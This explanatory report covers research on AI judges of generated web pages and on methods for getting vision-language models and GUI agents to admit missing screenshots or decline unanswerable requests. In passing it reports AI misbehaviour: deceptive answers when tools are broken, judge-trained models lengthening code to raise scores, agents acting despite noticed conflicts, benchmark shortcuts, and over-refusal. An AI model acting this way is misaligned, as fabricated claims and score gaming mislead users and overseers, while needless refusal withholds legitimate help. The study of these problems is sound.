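The Qwen team at Alibaba describes both kinds in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Its static judge checks screenshots and source code against a checklist averaging 26 items. The judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but its verdicts matched people's on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking, so the agreement rates are more relevant to a developer checking one claim about one page.

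Models trained with static judges also learned to write longer code, which raised their scores. The Qwen team avoided this with an interactive judge. One model plans all the clicks and other actions in advance, Playwright carries them out and records the screen, and another model judges frames from the recording along with the code. The team chose this over an agent that decides each action in turn because that costs more and errors accumulate. But a fixed plan can't adapt if the first click opens an unexpected dialog.

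*WebUIProof*, by Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), uses an agent that decides each action in turn. The agent tests whether a generated page meets its requirements fully, partly or not at all. It agreed with people on 82 to 86 of 100 pages, depending on which model had built them. Raising its limit from 5 steps to 15 increased agreement from 80.0% to 86.7%. The agent no longer ran out of steps, but its failures to find an element rose from 3.3% to 9.0%. If the agent can't find the Pay button and reports that the page doesn't have one, its report is also an ungrounded claim.

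Dou and colleagues measured consistency instead. Their judge operated finished websites and graded 999 checklist items in three separate sessions. It gave the same grade all three times for 89.8% of the items. Consistent grades can still be wrong, but the judge supported some of its findings with good evidence. For one page, it measured a 451-pixel offset between two cards that should have been in the same row, and compared pixels to confirm that images were covering some numbers.

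Model judges are less reliable on layout than on simple questions. In *WebMMU* (2025), people agreed with a model's grading of answers about web pages in 89% of cases. When the model scored pages built from mockups, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. A script can measure spacing and alignment from the elements' coordinates, so a judge is most useful for deciding whether the measured differences matter.

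In the study by Li and colleagues, adding a browser agent as a second judge alongside GPT-4.1 raised agreement with experts only from 65.0% to 66.2%. For interactive features, they counted a requirement as met if either judge approved it, so the agent could not overrule GPT-4.1 when GPT-4.1 accepted code that didn't work. A checker of visual claims could require both judges to approve, though it would then reject more true claims.

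One reason to run the simple checks first is that they need little computation. Once the page is loaded, a script adds almost none, while a screenshot judge needs at least one call to a model and a browser agent may need one for every step. Checking findings also takes people's time. Mishra and colleagues point out that a finding can be easy to generate but hard to verify, especially if it has no clear location or depends on a state of the page that has since disappeared.

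## Can models be made to say that they cannot see the screen?

Developers can make a model admit much more often that it can't see a screen, by changing its instructions, its training or the software around it. The gains depend on the wording of the request, and some methods also make models refuse questions they could have answered. Most of the experiments used photographs or written questions. The main exception studied GUI agents that had a screenshot but often ignored what it showed.

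### Three good answers

Suppose the developer sends the checkout log and asks, "What went wrong, and was the Pay button greyed out?" A good reply could do any or all of the following:

- Say what is missing: "I have the event log but no image of the page."
- Answer the part that the text settles: "The shopper clicked Pay four times, and the log records no payment request."
- Ask for the evidence: "Can you send a screenshot from the recording at 14:02:11?"

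Asadi and colleagues expect a grounded model to refuse and ask for the missing data. That suits a question about an X-ray the model never received, but refusing the developer's whole question would leave the information in the log unused. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention more broadly, to include partial answers and replies that point out what makes a question unanswerable.

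Developers can encourage each reply in several ways:

| Reply | Prompt | Training | Surrounding software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the image is missing | List the inputs and ask the model to report any that are absent | Reward admissions when the image has been removed | Count the images in the request and stop if there are none |
| Answer only what the text settles | Allow "not determinable" for each claim | Grade each claim against the input | Reject claims about colour that cite no image or computed style |
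| Ask for a screenshot | Say who can supply one, and from what moment | Include examples where asking is the best reply | Provide a screenshot tool or an upload button |

A software check is the most dependable way to catch a missing image, because a program can count attachments exactly before it calls the model. A program can't easily tell whether a log answers a particular question, so the model usually has to judge that.

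### Instructions to decline

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three open vision-language models on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. Some questions lacked context, rested on a false premise or described something vaguely, and about a third were subjective or philosophical. Either before or after the question, the researchers told the models to refuse and explain why if the image didn't contain enough evidence. The table shows how often each model refused.

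| Model | No instruction | Instruction before question | Instruction after question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 79.9% |

The instruction helped every model, but the better position for it differed between model families. A developer who switches models may have to retest the prompt.

A refusal doesn't prove that a model detected that evidence was missing. Another instruction told the models to refuse any request that "should not be answered", without mentioning images or evidence. InternVL3-2B then refused 55.3% of the questions, more than when it was told to look for evidence. The vaguer instruction may simply have made it more likely to refuse in general. Suresh and colleagues therefore also recorded the reason each model gave, and "the image doesn't show this" was the most common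 reason under both instructions.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain also helped text-only models, without making them much more likely to abstain when they should have answered. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they take to be poor reasoning about uncertainty.

### Training models to admit a problem

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that it could not complete, or could complete only in part, and rewarded it for saying so. There were three kinds:

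- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors.
- The incomplete requests mentioned earlier, such as a question whose image OpenAI had removed.

The broken tools resemble a screenshot tool that returns nothing. The table compares GPT-5 with thinking enabled to the older model o3. In the first two tests, a failure is an answer that OpenAI's grader classified as deceptive, and in AbstentionBench it is an answer given when the model should have abstained.

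| Test | o3 failures | GPT-5 failures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

GPT-5 improved most on tests that resembled its training, including the one with missing charts, where failures fell by about 90%. It improved only a little on AbstentionBench, which covers many other kinds of question. The tests also count failures differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that learning to admit one kind of problem doesn't carry over fully to others.

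AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, more than 35,000 in all. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, are subjective, concern events after a model's training, or lack necessary details. Those that lack details are the closest to a request with a missing screenshot. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A model might be asked how many apples Sam has left without being told how many Sam started with.

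Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all now old, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing facts. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. The team's benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, uses a small language model to judge which answers abstain, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time.

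Kirichenko and colleagues blame training that rewards only correct answers, much as Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scores. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, because GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, but OpenAI rewarded it for admitting problems.

Suresh and colleagues trained their three models on 10,000 examples from the same benchmark as their test questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised refusal rates from 14–35% to 88–95%, with no instruction in the prompt. But many responses, up to 30.8% for one model, combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. With ORPO, another training method, that share reached 33.2%. A mixed response about the checkout might be, "I can't see the page, so I can't be certain. The Pay button was greyed out."

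None of the trained models refused when asked to describe an image, and their scores on a general benchmark did not measurably change. But a request to describe an image is easy to distinguish from an unanswerable question. A harder test would use questions about small but visible details.

### Agents that should stop

Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, studied agents that receive an instruction they shouldn't carry out. They took ordinary instructions from collections of phone screens and had language models rewrite them to add one of two kinds of conflict:

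- In an instruction-internal conflict, the requested action contradicts its purpose. For example, the user asks the agent to click a delete button in order to save a file.
- In a conflict with the screen, the instruction doesn't match what the screenshot shows. For example, the user asks for the red button when every visible button is blue.

People checked the rewritten instructions, and the final test had 1,800 feasible instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that conflict with the screen. The correct response to either kind of conflict is to stop and report failure.

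Ten models carried out 74% of the feasible instructions on average, but stopped correctly for only 9% of the internal conflicts and 5% of the conflicts with the screen. GPT-5 stopped for 1.1% of the conflicts with the screen. The scoring is strict, because an agent also fails if it scrolls down to look for a red button. But in 74.4% of these cases, GPT-5 took the same type of action that the original instruction required. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

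Huang and colleagues then added a prompt telling the agent to check the instruction against the screen before acting. GPT-5's success on instructions that conflicted with the screen rose to 48.4%, without lowering its success on feasible ones. The prompt hardly helped some specialised agents, such as UI-Venus, whose success rate rose from 2.0% to 4.0%.

Their full method, ConflictGuard, combines the prompt with activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs. The researchers compared the hidden states for feasible and conflicting instructions to find a direction d that separates them. They found another direction, v, by comparing the states when the model was made to stop with those when it was made to click. If h is the current hidden state, the method applies this rule:

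if cos(h, d) > θ, replace h with h + αv

The cosine measures how closely h points in the direction d, θ is a threshold, and α sets the strength of the push towards stopping. Each kind of conflict has its own d and θ, and either kind can trigger the push. The table gives averages for the five open models that received the full method. The figures for the prompt alone are calculated from the results for each model.

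| Method | Feasible instructions completed | Conflicts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 6.9% |
| Prompt only | 74.8% | 28.2% |
| Prompt and steering | 73.1% | 58.6% |

The method lowers the completion rate on feasible instructions by less than three percentage points, but the agents still mishandle about four in ten conflicts. The threshold keeps that drop small. When Huang and colleagues applied the push to every instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B's completion rate on feasible instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2%, and UI-TARS's fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

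Steering requires access to a model's internals, so a developer who uses a commercial model through an API can use only the prompt. A product could also ask the user instead of stopping. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier agent, VeriOS, that asks a person for confirmation when conditions seem unreliable.

These agents failed to compare an instruction with a screenshot they had. A model with only a log has no screenshot, so the results don't show how often it would decline to describe one.

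### Comparing answers with and without the image

Software can test whether a screenshot affected an answer by repeating the question without it. The answer alone often doesn't show this. In a small study by Hong and Quan, people examined 25 invented answers to questions about black images. In each case, the model's probabilities suggested that it had registered the black image, but 20 of the answers gave no sign of this.

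One way to measure the effect of the image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities:

D = Σ p(a | image) × ln[p(a | image) / p(a | no image)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. Suppose we ask a model whether the Pay button is grey or blue. Without a screenshot, it gives grey a probability of 0.85.

- With one screenshot, the probability of blue rises from 0.15 to 0.95. D is then about 1.61, so the screenshot had a large effect.
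- With another, the probability of grey rises only from 0.85 to 0.90. D is about 0.01, so the model may have ignored the screenshot. It may also have read a grey button correctly, since that is what it expected anyway.

Hong and Quan used a similar measure, but with a black image instead of no image, to help decide which half of the questions each model should answer. Accuracy averaged 4.7 points higher on the chosen half than on the full set. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 8.9 points, but Pixtral-12B lost 0.7.

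The study that Asadi and colleagues cite as a companion to their own uses this comparison in a system for diagnosing heart disease. *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate models for electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, and a coordinating program that combines their answers. According to AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the guide to the system's code, the program runs three steps:

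1. It rephrases each question three times and compares the answers.
2. It asks the question without the image, and flags the answer if the model is similarly confident.
3. It calculates a confidence score from the agreement between the rephrasings and the difference that the image made. A low score leads to a refusal or a warning.

The guide reports a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asadi and colleagues say that the separate models produce mirages, so the program around them accounts for the 0% rate.

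A rate of zero is not very surprising when the test supplies no image, as in Phantom-0. Both versions of the question then reach the model without one, so the answers will usually be similar and the program will flag them. Counting the attached images would catch the same failure with far less computation. The comparison is more useful when an image is present but the model ignores it.

Even if a model does much better with an image than without one, it may not have used the right details. *ECG Mirage* (2026) gave models the correct patient's electrocardiogram, a different patient's, or none. On one task, the medical model MedGemma did better with the correct recording than with none, but no better than with another patient's. A developer could likewise repeat a question with a screenshot from another shopper's visit. If the button looks different in the second screenshot but the answer stays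 the same, the model probably didn't read the button.

This check needs an image to remove, so it doesn't work for a model that received only text. Removing part of the text is not a substitute. If the developer deletes the four clicks from the log, the model may stop saying that the button was greyed out, which would show that the claim depended on the clicks, but the claim would still be ungrounded. For text-only input, it works better to use the earlier rule that every claim about colour must cite an image or a computed style.

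### The cost of declining

Suppose users ask 100 questions about how screens look, and the text answers 40 of them. A model that always answers gives ungrounded answers to the other 60. A more cautious model declines 54 of those 60, but also declines 8 of the 40 it could have answered.

| Model | Answers given | Grounded | Ungrounded | Ungrounded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
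| Cautious | 38 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The cautious model's answers are much more trustworthy, but it answers only 38% of the questions. Whether it is the better model depends on how harmful an ungrounded answer is. If a grounded answer earns 1 point, an ungrounded one loses c points and declining earns 0, the model that always answers scores 40 − 60c per 100 questions and the cautious one scores 32 − 6c. The cautious model scores higher when c is above 8/54, or about 0.15.

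Caution helps less when the input is usually sufficient. Suppose the text settles 90 of the 100 questions, and the cautious model makes errors at the same rates as before. It now gives 72 grounded answers and one ungrounded answer, while the other model gives 90 and 10. The cautious model is better only if c is above 2. Over-refusal therefore does more harm in a product that usually has a screenshot than in one that works only from logs. Declining can also have value if it leads the user to send the missing screenshot.

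A model that declined every question would score perfectly on a test that counted only refusals of unanswerable questions. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the open model LLaVA correctly identified 96.7% of unanswerable questions, the highest rate in the comparison, but it also labelled almost all of the answerable ones unanswerable.

Some tests avoid this problem by pairing questions. *Dr. No* (2026) describes one called MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, made for example by removing the correct option or asking something that doesn't fit the image. Its "dual accuracy" gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the other, so a model that always declines would score zero. The cautious model above, which declines 90% of unanswerable questions and answers 80% of answerable ones, would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% if all its answers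 were correct and its errors on the two versions were independent.

Researchers could run a similar test for interfaces by asking a model for the colour of the Pay button twice, first with only a log and then with a log that includes the button's computed styles. A good model would decline to answer the first time and give the colour the second time.

### Empty hedging

A model can also avoid blame by adding "I may be mistaken" to almost every claim. If it does this for 95% of both its grounded and its ungrounded claims, the phrase doesn't help the reader tell them apart. For example, if 60% of all its claims are ungrounded, 60% of the hedged ones will be too.

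Scores also depend on how the judge treats hedging. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about physics in videos, the judge is told to count a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. "I'm not sure, but the button appears to be grey" would count as an answer under that rule, while the Phantom-0 judge would probably pass it. A developer who wants fewer ungrounded claims should use the stricter *TRAPSBench* rule, because training with the looser one could teach the model to add "appears to be" and keep guessing.

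A useful hedge says what is missing and how it affects the conclusion, and it disappears when the evidence arrives.

Training can make a model too cautious. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer successful step-by-step answers to invented ones. Its accuracy fell by 10.7 points as it became uniformly cautious on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present.

### Do the gains carry over to new prompts?

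A model that declines to answer in a test may still answer in ordinary use. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that many benchmarks prompt models to judge whether a question is answerable, and so don't measure whether they would decline unprompted. An "unanswerable" option in a multiple-choice test gives a similar hint, which is absent from the developer's question about the Pay button.

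Models can also pass these tests by recognising how researchers made the unanswerable questions. One benchmark, TUBench, uses images of tables with cells blanked out. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining*, a simple classifier could identify the altered images with over 99% accuracy without seeing the questions. A model trained on such examples might learn to decline whenever a cell is empty. To avoid this shortcut, the paper's own benchmark uses unedited photographs that don't contain the answer.

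Even a small change to a prompt can affect whether a model answers or refuses. When Suresh and colleagues moved an instruction from before the question to after it, models switched between the two for 14% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the instruction.

Changing a model's internal activity may generalize better than any single prompt wording. Suresh and colleagues also steered models along a direction taken from questions that each model had naturally answered or refused. This raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, though only by 1 to 15 points. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but that their answers often don't reflect the difference, which may explain why steering works.

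Huang and colleagues tested ConflictGuard, without adjusting its directions or thresholds, on a separate set of instructions whose targets were ambiguous or missing from the screen. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from 19.2% to 73.2%, and UI-TARS's from 26.8% to 42.1%. These gains make it less likely that the method had only learned to recognise the style of the rewritten instructions.

The method was less successful in longer tasks. In 50 of them, the conflict became clear only after several steps, such as when an agent has to open a page to find out that a button isn't there. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of these tasks without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with the full method.
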